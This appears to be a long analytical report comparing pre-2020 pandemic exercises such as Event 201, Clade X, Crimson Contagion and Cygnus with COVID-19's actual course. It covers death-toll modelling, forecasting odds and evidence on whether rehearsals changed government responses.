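Several of the misses concern how people reacted. In Event 201, the number of cases doubles every week at first, and growth slows only when the virus begins to run out of people to infect. Rivers modelled its spread by adding 300 of the world's largest cities one after another, each starting with one to four imported cases. This produces a convincing map of a growing disaster, but the public appears in the script mostly as case counts or opinion poll figures. A script of this kind has little room for people who stay at home because they are afraid, go out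 again when they are bored, or refuse a vaccine because they distrust the government offering it.

Some evidence suggests that this was a factual mistake as well as a convenience for the scriptwriters. Atkeson and Kissler argue that the behavioural response was surprisingly large and long-lasting compared with past influenza pandemics and the models built on them. British officials had already recognised, as one of the main lessons of Cygnus, that they needed to understand better how the public would react to a severe influenza pandemic.

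A script with fixed reactions helps to explain why the exercises missed national stay-at-home orders, partisan division and the limits of official information. It doesn't explain why Event 201 ruled out an early vaccine or assumed that the virus was mostly not airborne, since neither depends on how the public behaves. Those errors seem more likely to come from copying recent outbreaks. Event 201 based its imaginary disease mainly on SARS and kept several of its traits. SARS never got a licensed vaccine, and it disappeared before it could produce a long series of variants.

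The sponsors probably had some influence too. HHS could hardly have invited the White House to an exercise in which the president contradicts HHS's own scientists. Inglesby told Stern that too many exercises are designed to keep participants from feeling demoralised, when they ought to be "exercising to the point of failure". Jennifer Nuzzo, who directs Brown University's Pandemic Center, warned Stern that players stop engaging with an exercise if they find it too overwhelming.

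SPARS is the best evidence that the fixed reactions were a choice. It was intended for people who communicate with the public about health risks, so it focused on the public's reaction, and it anticipated resistance to a vaccine three years before a COVID-19 vaccine existed. Clade X and Event 201 came from the same centre, but they were designed for ministers and business leaders and had them debate shortages, borders and money.

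The Center's later exercises cover more of what the earlier ones missed. In a 2022 simulation in Brussels, current and former foreign ministers had to deal with misinformation, public resistance to restrictions, and governments with different attitudes to expert advice. The imaginary virus was an enterovirus, but Eric Toner, who had led Event 201, told Stern that some participants "kept coming back to" what they had done about COVID-19.

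## Whether the exercises got the death toll and the odds right

Scenarios that assume people never change their habits usually overestimate deaths. Event 201's scenario, which ended with 65 million deaths, made this assumption. Death tolls in other exercises ranged from 586,000 in the United States to 150 million worldwide. An exercise's total can be close to COVID-19's for bad reasons, so it helps to know how the organisers arrived at it.

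### How Event 201 reached 65 million deaths

Rivers used differential equations to model how quickly people in a city move between six groups. Four are the mildly ill, the severely ill, the recovered and the dead. The other two are presumably people who can still catch the virus and people who are incubating it, as in most models of this type. Half of the people who fall ill have mild illness and always recover. The other half need hospital care, and on average 14% of them die, so the fatality rate for all cases is 7%.

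The outbreak begins in a large South American city, and travellers carry it to 300 of the world's largest cities at an increasing rate. Rivers ran the model separately for each city, with settings drawn at random. The reproduction number averaged 1.7 but ranged from 1.1 to 2.6 between cities. The death rate in hospital also varied, because some health systems would cope better than others.

The case counts that the players saw included only severe illness, since health authorities would probably miss most mild cases, and left out everyone who lived outside the modelled cities. Rivers therefore called the numbers "conservative", but she also acknowledged an assumption that tends to make them too high. Her epidemic follows a smooth path, whereas a real one keeps changing course, partly because people change their behaviour, which usually slows the spread. In the model, people in a city where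 many have died meet as many others as people in a city with a single case.

Eric Toner, who directed the exercise, told Nautilus that he was reasonably confident in the model for the first few months of the scenario, but that its simplicity later led to "very large error ranges". The exercise's most famous number, 65 million deaths, is the total at month 18, so it falls in the period for which he trusted the model least.

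### What the virus would do if nobody reacted

A short calculation shows what these settings imply for the whole world. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share of people who eventually catch the virus, z, satisfies the final-size equation:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

Suppose each infected person exposes R0 others, chosen at random from the whole population. If a share z of the population is eventually infected, the average person is exposed R0 × z times. Some people are exposed several times and others never, and the chance of never being exposed is exp(−R0 × z). This equals 1 − z, the share of the population that escapes infection.

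The equation has no simple algebraic solution, but it can be solved by starting with a guess and using each answer as the next guess. With an R0 of 1.7, a guess of 0.5 on the right-hand side gives 0.57, 0.57 gives 0.62, and the answers settle at about 0.69. So about 69% of the world's 7.7 billion people would catch Event 201's virus, and 7% of those infected, about 370 million, would die.

For the original strain of COVID-19, an R0 of 2.5 and a fatality rate of 0.7% are reasonable round numbers. They give a z of about 0.89 and 48 million deaths. Swapping the fatality rates shows which setting matters more:

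| Fatality rate | R0 of 1.7 (69% infected) | R0 of 2.5 (89% infected) |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 370 million deaths | 480 million deaths |
| 0.7% | 37 million deaths | 48 million deaths |

The more contagious virus kills only about 30% more people, because even the less contagious one reaches most of the population. The choice of fatality rate changes the death toll tenfold, and that rate was also harder to know in advance than contagiousness. If we use 0.47%, the median rate across countries in April 2020, the estimate falls from 48 million deaths to 32 million.

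The equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that survivors stay immune, that no vaccine arrives and that nobody tries to avoid infection. The last assumption makes the figure of 370 million especially hard to believe, because if one infected person in 14 were dying, most people would stay at home without waiting for an order.

Event 201's total is much lower than 370 million, mainly because it covers only the modelled cities. The world's 300 largest cities have very roughly 1.4 billion inhabitants. If 69% of them caught the virus and 7% of those died, there would be 68 million deaths, very close to the script's figure. The total probably also leaves out a few later deaths, since the pandemic was slowing but not over at 18 months. According to *The Event 201 scenario*, the pandemic would continue until there was a vaccine or 80–90% of the world's population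 had been exposed. By the final-size equation, reaching that level of exposure would require an R0 of about 2.0 to 2.6, so the scriptwriters seem to have imagined a more contagious virus than the one Rivers modelled.

### Two errors that partly cancelled

Event 201's death toll was more than four times the 14.9 million excess deaths that WHO estimated for 2020 and 2021, even though the exercise covered 18 months and the estimate covers 24. The toll was about three times WHO's estimate of 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023, but that comparison is less fair because the period is much longer.

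We can roughly separate the error in the fatality rate from the error in the number of infections. At a fatality rate of 7%, 65 million deaths imply about 930 million infections. For COVID-19 I use 0.4%, which is between the median national rates for April 2020 and the start of 2021. At that rate, 14.9 million excess deaths imply about 3.7 billion infections, though this is approximate because some of those deaths had other causes, such as overwhelmed hospitals.

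| | Event 201 | COVID-19, 2020–2021 | Event 201 as a multiple of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 0.93 billion | About 3.7 billion | 0.25 |
| Share who die | 7% | About 0.4% | 17.5 |
| Deaths | 65 million | 14.9 million | 4.4 |

Event 201's imaginary virus was far deadlier than COVID-19 but infected far fewer people. Correcting only one of these errors would still have left the death toll far from the truth. If the virus had infected as many people as COVID-19 did, it would have killed about 260 million. Lowering only its fatality rate to match COVID-19's would have cut the toll to fewer than 4 million.

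The errors could easily have cancelled completely. The imaginary pandemic passed 15 million deaths before reaching 65 million. If the organisers had ended the scenario then, its death toll would have matched WHO's estimate almost exactly, even though both inputs would have been just as wrong.

Adalja and Warmbrod wrote that about half of all patients in Event 201 would need a hospital bed, many of them in intensive care. Only a few per cent of people infected with COVID-19 needed one, and most of the severe cases were in old people. Even with a quarter as many infections as COVID-19, Event 201's virus would have sent roughly three times as many people to hospital. A hospital manager preparing for it would have planned for far too many patients and seen no particular need to protect care homes.

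Anyone who scored Event 201 in March 2020 would have reached a different verdict. Nautilus reported that month that each person with COVID-19 seemed to infect 2 to 2.5 others, and cited a new estimate that 5.7% of patients died. By those figures, the exercise had underestimated the spread and got the fatality rate nearly right. Researchers had not yet done the antibody surveys that revealed how many infections doctors were missing.

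### The tolls in Crimson Contagion and Clade X

HHS's scenario for Crimson Contagion included forecasts of 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States, and a "90% chance" that the pandemic would be of very high severity. HHS set these figures before the exercise began, and the players' decisions did not affect them. The 90% cannot be scored for accuracy because it refers to a fictional outbreak.

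In the projection, a third of Americans fall ill and about 0.5% of those die. Those inputs look surprisingly accurate. CDC later estimated that by September 2021 COVID-19 had caused about 124 million symptomatic illnesses, 7.5 million hospital admissions and 921,000 deaths in the country. But the match is partly due to stopping the count in that month. By the end of 2022, excess deaths had reached 1.35 million, more than twice the exercise's toll. COVID-19 also took 20 months to cause those 124 million illnesses in a country that was trying to suppress it, whereas an influenza pandemic would normally cause that many within a year.

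Clade X comes with several death tolls, and newspapers did not always explain which one they were using:

- At the meeting set eight weeks into the outbreak, the players saw a projection of 500,000 to 2 million American deaths over the next year, and more than 50 million worldwide.
- At month five, the global count stood at about 3.1 million deaths.
- The scenario ended with 150 million deaths worldwide and at least 15 million in the United States.
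- The 900 million in some headlines was Toner's estimate for a world in which vaccine attempts kept failing, not the toll in the script.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote that the 150 million people died "within a year", but Business Insider said the scenario ended at 20 months. HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* also gave the figure of 20 months, blaming the toll on the failure to develop a vaccine in that time. The longer period is more likely. At month five the players heard that a vaccine might be ready in another six to nine months, so a scenario that ended after a year would have stopped before the vaccine was clearly late.

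Toner's figure of 900 million deaths roughly follows from the scenario's assumptions about the disease. Half of all patients fall severely ill and about 20% of those die, so the overall fatality rate is about 10%. With an R0 of 2.5, the final-size equation then gives about 680 million deaths. Reaching 900 million requires a fatality rate of about 13%, which is plausible in the script, where hospitals are turning patients away and many people die at home.

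The scenario also differed from COVID-19 in where people died. For most of the day, the players saw a catastrophe that was mainly abroad. In the figures that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security showed them for month five, 3,543 of the 3.1 million dead were American, or about one in 900. Five months into COVID-19, more than a quarter of the world's reported deaths were in the United States.

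| Exercise | Deaths in the script | Place | COVID-19 excess deaths | Script as a multiple of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 201 | 65 million | World | 14.9 million (2020–2021) | 4.4 |
| Clade X | 150 million | World | 14.9 million (2020–2021) | 10 |
| Clade X | 15 million | United States | 1.35 million (2020–2022) | 11 |
| Crimson Contagion | 586,000 | United States | 1.35 million (2020–2022) | 0.4 |
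| Cygnus | 200,000–400,000 | United Kingdom | 180,000 (2020–2022) | 1.1–2.2 |

Cygnus's death toll comes closest to the actual one, although its virus was influenza. The match is partly another case of errors cancelling out, since Britain kept its toll down to 180,000 with lockdowns and vaccines that the exercise did not include. The table shows no general tendency to exaggerate. The Johns Hopkins exercises, designed to alarm senior leaders, had death tolls that were far too high, but the government exercises, designed to test plans, came much closer, and one had a toll that was too low.

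### Models that put odds on a death toll

None of these scripts gave the probability of a pandemic as deadly as the one it described. Insurers had long estimated such probabilities for hurricanes and earthquakes using catastrophe models, which simulate many thousands of possible disasters to estimate the yearly probability of losses above any given size.

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues describe how to do this for disease in *Pandemics*, a chapter in a 2017 World Bank volume. The modellers first estimate a range for each important quantity, such as how contagious a new virus might be, how deadly, and how often one appears. They then draw a value from each range, favouring likely values, and simulate the virus's spread day by day through the world's population and transport networks. After millions of simulations, they select pandemics for a catalogue in which each kind appears about as often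 as it should in reality. Finally, they rank the pandemics by deaths. If 1,000 of 100,000 simulated years contain a pandemic that kills more than 68 million people, the chance of one that deadly is 1% a year.

The 2017 results were for influenza. Madhav and colleagues thought that coronaviruses were a smaller burden, because they usually needed closer and longer contact to spread. After COVID-19, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, ran a new version that covered influenza and coronaviruses together:

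| Deaths worldwide, at least | Yearly chance, 2017 model | Yearly chance, 2023 model |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 million | 1% | About 5% |
| 22 million | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| About 34 million | 0.1% | About 2% |
| 68 million | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| 150 million | Under 0.1% | 0.3% |

This table supplies the odds that the exercises' organisers left out. Anyone who looked up Event 201's toll in the World Bank's chapter in October 2019 would have found that an influenza pandemic that deadly had less than a one in 1,000 chance of starting in any given year. Four years later, much the same team put the chance of a similar toll at about one in 100. For a toll like COVID-19's, the estimate rose from one in 500 to about one in 35.

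Adding coronaviruses explains less than half of the increase. In 2017, the team estimated that pandemic influenza killed a little over 230,000 people a year on average, or perhaps 520,000 with indirect deaths. In 2023, its estimate for influenza alone was 1.6 million, though no influenza pandemic had occurred in between. Madhav and colleagues explain in the World Bank's later edition that they had improved the model, allowed for unreported cases and updated the population figures. These may all be good reasons, but if such changes can multiply an estimate by three to seven, the 2.9% is much less certain than it looks.

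### A scenario with odds attached

One scenario did come with a probability. In *São Paulo Virus Pandemic Scenario*, Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues (2014) at the University of Cambridge imagined an influenza strain called H8N8 that infects 43% of the world's population. They wrote it so that companies could test whether they would survive such a shock. It has four versions:

| Version | Deaths | Length of the wave |
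|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19 million | 7 months |
| Poor public health response | 22 million | 8 months |
| Vaccine arrives too late | 24 million | 9 months |
| Both failures | 25 million | 12 months |

Of all the scenarios here, this one has the death toll closest to COVID-19's. Its economic estimate was also good, with world output shrinking by 2.5% at the worst point of the standard version, compared with an actual fall of about 3% in 2020. The imaginary virus kills a third of a percent of the people it infects, close to the median national rate for COVID-19 at the start of 2021. But multiplying that rate by the number of infections gives only about 10 million deaths. The rest of the scenario's deaths presumably come from overwhelmed hospitals, which the Cambridge team says would raise the toll.

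The team put the chance of a pandemic this severe at about 1% a year, an estimate based on expert opinion and "not rigorously determined". It also insisted that the scenario was not a prediction. The scenario shouldn't be read as one now, because it was one of a series of extreme scenarios about wars, cyberattacks, financial crises and other shocks. Ruffle and colleagues list more than 50 possible causes of such shocks, each able to produce a shock about once a century, and expect a global company to face one every few years. With a list that long, one of the scenarios will probably resemble the next disaster.

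### How far to trust the 2–3% estimate

The best-known result of the 2023 model is that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of starting in any given year. If the risk stays constant, the chance over ten years is 18–26%, from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is the annual chance. The annual estimate depends on which COVID-19 death toll is used. Madhav and colleagues mention 6.5 million reported deaths in the same passage, but their table puts the chance of a toll that size at nearly 5% a year. The 2–3% corresponds to tolls of about 22 to 35 million, so it fits WHO's current figure for excess deaths but not the reported deaths that a reader might assume it refers to.

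The published margins of error also understate the real uncertainty. For the one-in-35-year pandemic, the range is 18 to 25 million deaths. According to the 2023 paper, this range covers only chance variation in which simulated years are sampled, not the possibility that the model is wrong.

The model may well be wrong about the public's reaction, as Event 201 was. According to the technical annex in Sharma's *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, the model assumes that countermeasures other than vaccines reduce the spread of pandemic influenza by only 3–10%. Most of the simulated influenza viruses have an R0 of about 2, so by the final-size equation, a 10% cut would reduce the share of people infected from about 80% to 73%. In the winter of 2020–21, measures against COVID-19 almost eliminated seasonal influenza in many countries. Pandemic influenza spreads more easily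 because fewer people are immune, but badly frightened people would surely reduce its spread by more than 10%. Influenza accounts for nearly two-thirds of the expected deaths, so this assumption probably makes the model's largest pandemics too deadly. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that an intense response could lead to better outcomes than they estimate, and that a collapse of society could lead to much worse ones.

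The model also leaves out pandemics caused by terrorist attacks, laboratory accidents or pathogens that nobody has yet identified as a threat to people, so Madhav and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound. The odds beside Clade X's toll in the table are for a natural virus that kills as many people, and do not include the chance of terrorists building one.

COVID-19 partly tests the model's estimates of where deaths occur. In the model, sub-Saharan Africa's average death rate from respiratory pandemics is more than double that of the North Atlantic countries. In 2020 and 2021 the pattern was reversed, with 11 excess deaths per 10,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 22 in the North Atlantic. Madhav and colleagues suggest missing records and Africa's young population as explanations. The second is convincing for COVID-19, which killed relatively few young people. A pandemic that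 killed young adults, as influenza did in 1918, might well follow the model's pattern.

### Forecasts made in early 2020

Once the outbreak had started, forecasters could work on narrower questions that would be settled within weeks. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, asked its best forecasters how many cases WHO would report by 20 March 2020. On 20 February they put the chance of more than 200,000 cases at 3%. WHO's count on 20 March was about 234,000.

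The forecast was less foolish than it looks now. On 20 February the case count was about 76,000, nearly all in China, where new cases were falling. Reaching 200,000 required large epidemics elsewhere, and few countries were testing for them. Still, a forecaster who had said 30% would deserve ten times as much credit for this question.

Experts also guessed too low. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, for four predictions about the pandemic up to the end of the year. For each, they gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. On average, the experts' ranges contained 1.8 of the four answers, when well-calibrated ranges would have contained three. More than 2,000 members of the public did worse.

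The survey's more than 500 expert predictions all concern the same pandemic in the same year, so one surprise, such as a large second wave, could make most of them wrong together. They show that the experts were overconfident about COVID-19, but testing whether such experts are usually overconfident would require their predictions about many unrelated events.

The most influential estimate of those months is harder to judge. In March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London calculated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Britain if neither the government nor the public responded. The government ordered a lockdown a week later, so Britain's much lower toll does not show that the estimate was wrong.

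### What a century with one COVID-19 can show

Yearly odds are harder still to test, because each year supplies only one result. But the quiet years count as well. No respiratory pandemic that began between 1919 and 2019 was nearly as deadly as COVID-19. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly a million people. (HIV has killed more than 35 million since 1981, but it spreads in a different way and over decades.) If we treat COVID-19 as starting in 2020, we can ask how likely each estimate made that whole record:

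| Yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 | Chance of none in 101 years | Chance of none, then one in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.01% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 36% | 0.36% |
| 2.5% | 8% | 0.19% |

The record is strong evidence against an annual chance of one in 10,000, since it would be about 37 times more likely if the chance were 1%. It barely distinguishes between the other three estimates. The Cambridge team's rough 1% fits best, but only by a factor of about two. The 2017 model's 0.2% and the 2023 model's 2.5% fit almost equally well, although the second is more than twelve times the first. The higher figure makes COVID-19 more likely, but it makes the century without such a pandemic less likely by nearly as much.

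This calculation assumes that the risk was the same in 1930 as in 2019. Madhav and colleagues think it has been rising, because people travel more and come into closer contact with wild animals, and because viruses seem to be jumping from animals to people more often. If they are right, the quiet decades are weaker evidence about today's risk, and the case for 2–3% is stronger. That case would then depend mostly on the evidence for the rise, and only slightly on COVID-19.

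## Whether rehearsing changed what governments did

An exercise can be worth holding if officials fix something because of it, even if its virus, death toll and odds turn out to be wrong. The clearest example is from South Korea, where scientists rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown disease two weeks before Wuhan reported one.

### A test for any coronavirus

On 17 December 2019, about two dozen infectious disease specialists took part in a tabletop exercise at South Korea's disease control agency. In the scenario, which The Japan Times described from an undisclosed government document, a South Korean family gets pneumonia after a trip to China, and the disease spreads to colleagues and medical workers. The participants had to decide which tests to run, and in what order, to find the cause. According to *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks*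 (2020), they ruled out known diseases, turned to genetic sequencing and identified a new coronavirus.

*Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, reports that the players also found the agency lacked a test it needed, one that would detect any coronavirus, whether from people or animals. An ordinary PCR test detects genetic material specific to one virus, so scientists can't design it until they know that virus's sequence. A pan-coronavirus test detects part of a gene that varies little across the coronavirus family. It can therefore pick up a previously unknown coronavirus, but the laboratory must then sequence the sample to identify the virus.

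| Date | What the South Korean agency did |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2019 | Held the exercise |
| 3 January 2020 | Decided to test suspected cases for 31 known pathogens, and prepared a pan-coronavirus test as well |
| 7 January | Tested its first suspected patient, with negative results |
| 19–20 January | Found the virus in a traveller from Wuhan at Incheon airport, the country's first confirmed case |
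| 22–24 January | Had all 18 regional public laboratories running the pan-coronavirus test |
| 31 January | Had 19 public institutions ready to use a faster test for the new virus alone |
| 9 March | Had 118 institutions, 95 of them hospitals, able to run about 20,000 tests a day |

One of the experts told The Japan Times that the exercise had led directly to tools South Korea used within a month. That is fair for the pan-coronavirus test, but the 20,000 tests a day were of a different kind, which the agency adapted later from a protocol on WHO's website. Companies made kits for this test under an emergency authorisation procedure that South Korea had introduced after its 2015 MERS outbreak, which killed 38 people. Hallett heard that the country also responded to that outbreak by building spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing.

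A laboratory task force set up in 2018 deserves some of the credit for the agency's response in January. It had sorted unknown diseases into five groups by symptoms and written a testing sequence for each, and the agency followed the respiratory sequence. The task force had also been preparing its coronavirus scenario since September 2018.

Without the exercise, the agency would probably have added the pan-coronavirus test a little later. Other scientists had published such a test in 2008. Kim and colleagues say reports of a suspected new coronavirus in Wuhan also influenced the agency's decision. Thai scientists used a similar method to confirm a case a week before South Korea did.

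The exercise therefore gave South Korea perhaps an extra week of testing in the regions. By 30 January the agency had tested 500 people and found seven cases. A week matters because, at an R0 of 2.5 with five days between rounds of infection, new cases multiply by about 3.6 in that time. But the exercise did not prevent a large outbreak in the city of Daegu in February. The country was able to get through that outbreak by testing because it had built up its laboratories after MERS.

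### What became of Cygnus's 22 lessons

British officials had more than three years to act on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus, an influenza exercise held in October 2016, before COVID-19 arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) obtained a government table of their progress, *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation*, which its website dates to 26 June 2020. Of the 22 lessons, officials counted eight as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. In Scotland, eight lessons were still incomplete when the pandemic arrived, according to Hallett.

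The British count of eight completed lessons is generous. One lesson was that the four nations' health ministers and chief medical officers should meet regularly during a pandemic, and officials marked it complete partly because those meetings were happening during COVID-19. They also marked two lessons on overwhelmed hospitals complete, though the work consisted of internal briefing papers and the NHS was still writing the guidance that hospitals would use in November 2019.

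The unfinished lessons included several that mattered a great deal in 2020:

- The Department for Education had drafted a legal clause for closing schools, but its study of how closures would affect society was still in progress.
- The health department had finished a policy paper on how social care could expand, but had paused its plan to issue guidance to the sector. It sent a separate draft strategy for community care out for comment in February 2019, then moved the staff to other work.
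- Officials learned in November 2019 that some areas could handle far fewer deaths than the plans assumed.
- The Foreign Office was still considering Britons abroad. Cygnus's planners had assumed that they would come home only for medical care, and had used "repatriation" to mean the return of bodies.

Some of the work proved useful during COVID-19, such as the draft bill behind the Coronavirus Act. The health department also held "sleeping contracts", under which researchers agree in advance to start a study when a pandemic begins. After Cygnus, officials reviewed these contracts and widened three of them from influenza to other dangerous infections. One of the three was for telephone surveys of how the public was receiving official advice, and the government activated it for COVID-19. The contracts were cheap, with Hallett putting the total commitment for nine of them at about £3.8 million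 between 2009 and January 2020.

### Why the work stopped

The usual explanation is Brexit. From late 2018, the government moved emergency planners to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which officials had set up in March 2017 to act on Cygnus, did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. It next met on 23 January 2020, the day China locked down Wuhan.

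But the work was late before Yellowhammer began. In August 2017, Katharine Hammond of the Cabinet Office warned of "a lack of resource committed to the programme". The board was due to finish in early 2018, and that April ministers gave it another year. The committee of ministers that had ordered the work did not meet after February 2017. Hallett concludes that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer.

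Two former ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, argued that Yellowhammer also helped. The government recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could later move to pandemic work, and learned more about the supply of medicines. This is plausible, but extra staff could not make up for unfinished plans.

Such interruptions were common. One official told Hallett that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had pulled Cabinet Office staff away from other tasks. A programme that needs several uninterrupted years is therefore unlikely to finish.

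Exercise Alice, the February 2016 MERS exercise, was followed up less well because nobody was responsible for acting on it. The head of the health department told the Hallett inquiry that officials had completed only some of its 12 actions. They never wrote the briefing paper on South Korea's response to MERS. In September 2020 the department admitted that a better understanding of Asian countries "might have enabled us to start to build testing systems earlier".

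American officials had little time to act on Crimson Contagion. Robert Kadlec's message with the main findings went out only three weeks before the announcement from Wuhan and six weeks before the first confirmed American case, which was too late to build mask factories. The South Koreans had even less time, since they held their exercise eight days after Kadlec's message, but their task was smaller. Their agency needed a test that its own laboratory could prepare, while HHS wanted a $10 billion fund and clearer legal powers, which required Congress and the White House.

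### Studies of whether exercises work

These few memorable cases can't show what exercises usually achieve, and researchers who looked for broader evidence have found little. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, describe the effect of exercises on real emergencies as "an underdeveloped area of research". They searched four databases for studies of how to run exercises well and found 15 that qualified. Ten of these evaluated a single exercise, often with the organisers assessing their own work, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

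Most evaluators ask participants for their opinion. After an exercise described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that "we are better prepared for a future health emergency". They may well have been right, but people who have just spent a day on an exercise are likely to think it was useful. Many participants in Cygnus could have given the same answer in 2016, before work on most of its lessons stalled.

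The best test so far of whether rehearsing changes a response comes from a bombing. In March 2017, health workers in Manchester held two exercises to practise a new plan for sharing out casualties among hospitals. One was a tabletop exercise with 108 participants, and the other simulated a suicide bombing and shooting at the airport. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

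Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed staff who had responded to terrorist attacks. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester, and interviewed 21 people. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared. In the interviews, staff described following the plan they had recently practised and helping colleagues who had missed the exercises.

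This is weaker than the "strong objective evidence" Skryabina and colleagues call it, because they measured how prepared people felt and did not compare what happened to patients. Staff who attend exercises may also be more senior or more interested in emergencies than those who don't. A public inquiry later found that the fire service took more than two hours to reach the arena, although Manchester's emergency services had rehearsed a terrorist attack together the year before. Still, the interviews give believable accounts of how practice helped hospital staff. Conditions were close to ideal, because the exercise studied had rehearsed a similar attack in the same city only two months earlier. A health ministry that rehearses for a pandemic can expect to wait years for one, and by then many of the people who practised will have changed jobs.

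Better studies are hard to do because large emergencies are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 but had little systematic data on which programmes worked. A researcher could randomly assign towns to hold an exercise or not, but might wait decades for an outbreak in which to compare them.

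Evidence of how exercises affect real responses is still limited. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* examined public documents on health security in Europe and made 21 observations about exercises, learning and recovery. Seven include evidence from a completed exercise, and only one includes evidence from a real event. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, which covers 29 papers, states that there is "no doubt" that exercises are an excellent tool, but also calls for more rigorous evaluation. Its call for evaluation is easier to support than its claim that exercises are excellent.

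### The index that ranked America first

Another approach is to compare countries. In October 2019, the month of Event 201, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published the Global Health Security Index. It scores 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The index has 140 questions in six categories, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. One indicator covers whether a country exercises its response plans.

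The index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, and both then had many deaths. Early studies suggested that this was part of a pattern. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared scores with reported deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relationship, and −1 a perfect match in the opposite direction.)

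The results of these studies depended on their timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with death rates in the larger European Union countries and the UK. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic and had vanished by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates, as the index's makers would have hoped.

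Reported deaths are also a poor basis for comparing rich and poor countries. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. A country with good laboratories and death registers scores well on the index and also reports a larger share of its COVID-19 deaths.

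Age causes a similar problem, since countries with high scores tend to have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, dealt with both problems in 183 countries. They used excess deaths instead of reported ones, and divided them by the number of deaths each country would have had at American death rates:

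ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group i, and pᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country. If American rates would have produced 10,000 deaths and the country had 18,000, the ratio is 1.8.

The correlation between countries' index scores and their excess death rates was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 after, so better-prepared countries did somewhat better once age was taken into account. The adjusted correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. The indicator for exercising response plans had a correlation of only −0.12, which could easily be chance. The index's measure of government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60.

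The main result depends on one American institute's estimates of excess deaths, and it disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from WHO or *The Economist* instead. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the researchers published the checks that weakened it.

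Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, reached a different answer using data from the same institute. They studied infections and the infection fatality rate separately in 177 countries, adjusting for age, income and other factors such as altitude. Measures of preparedness had no meaningful association with either. Countries had fewer infections where people trusted the government and one another more, and where there was less corruption. If the link with trust between people were causal, raising that trust everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented 40% of the world's infections. That assumption is doubtful, because Denmark differs from most countries in many other ways.

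The most recent study suggests why the results conflict. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all 59, higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the relationship was no longer statistically significant in most years. The index seems to largely measure how rich and well run a country is. Still, splitting the countries into two groups makes a modest effect harder to detect, so preparedness may have helped a little.

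None of this is strong evidence for or against exercises. One indicator can't distinguish Cygnus from the South Korean drill, because both tested a response plan. Distinguishing them requires looking at what officials did afterwards.

### What the useful exercises had in common

| Proposed action | Exercise | Who had to act | Money or staff | Result by early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-coronavirus test | South Korean drill | The agency's own laboratory | Already in place | In use within three weeks |
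| Emergency bill | Cygnus | Health department and Cabinet Office | Officials' time | Draft ready to adapt |
| Wider research contracts | Cygnus | Health department | Contracts already signed | Telephone surveys ready to start |
| More capacity in social care | Cygnus | Health department, with councils and care providers | Staff moved to Brexit | Policy paper finished, guidance for the sector paused |
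| Paper on South Korea and MERS | Alice | Nobody named | None | Not written |
| $10 billion emergency fund | Crimson Contagion | Congress | None | Not created |

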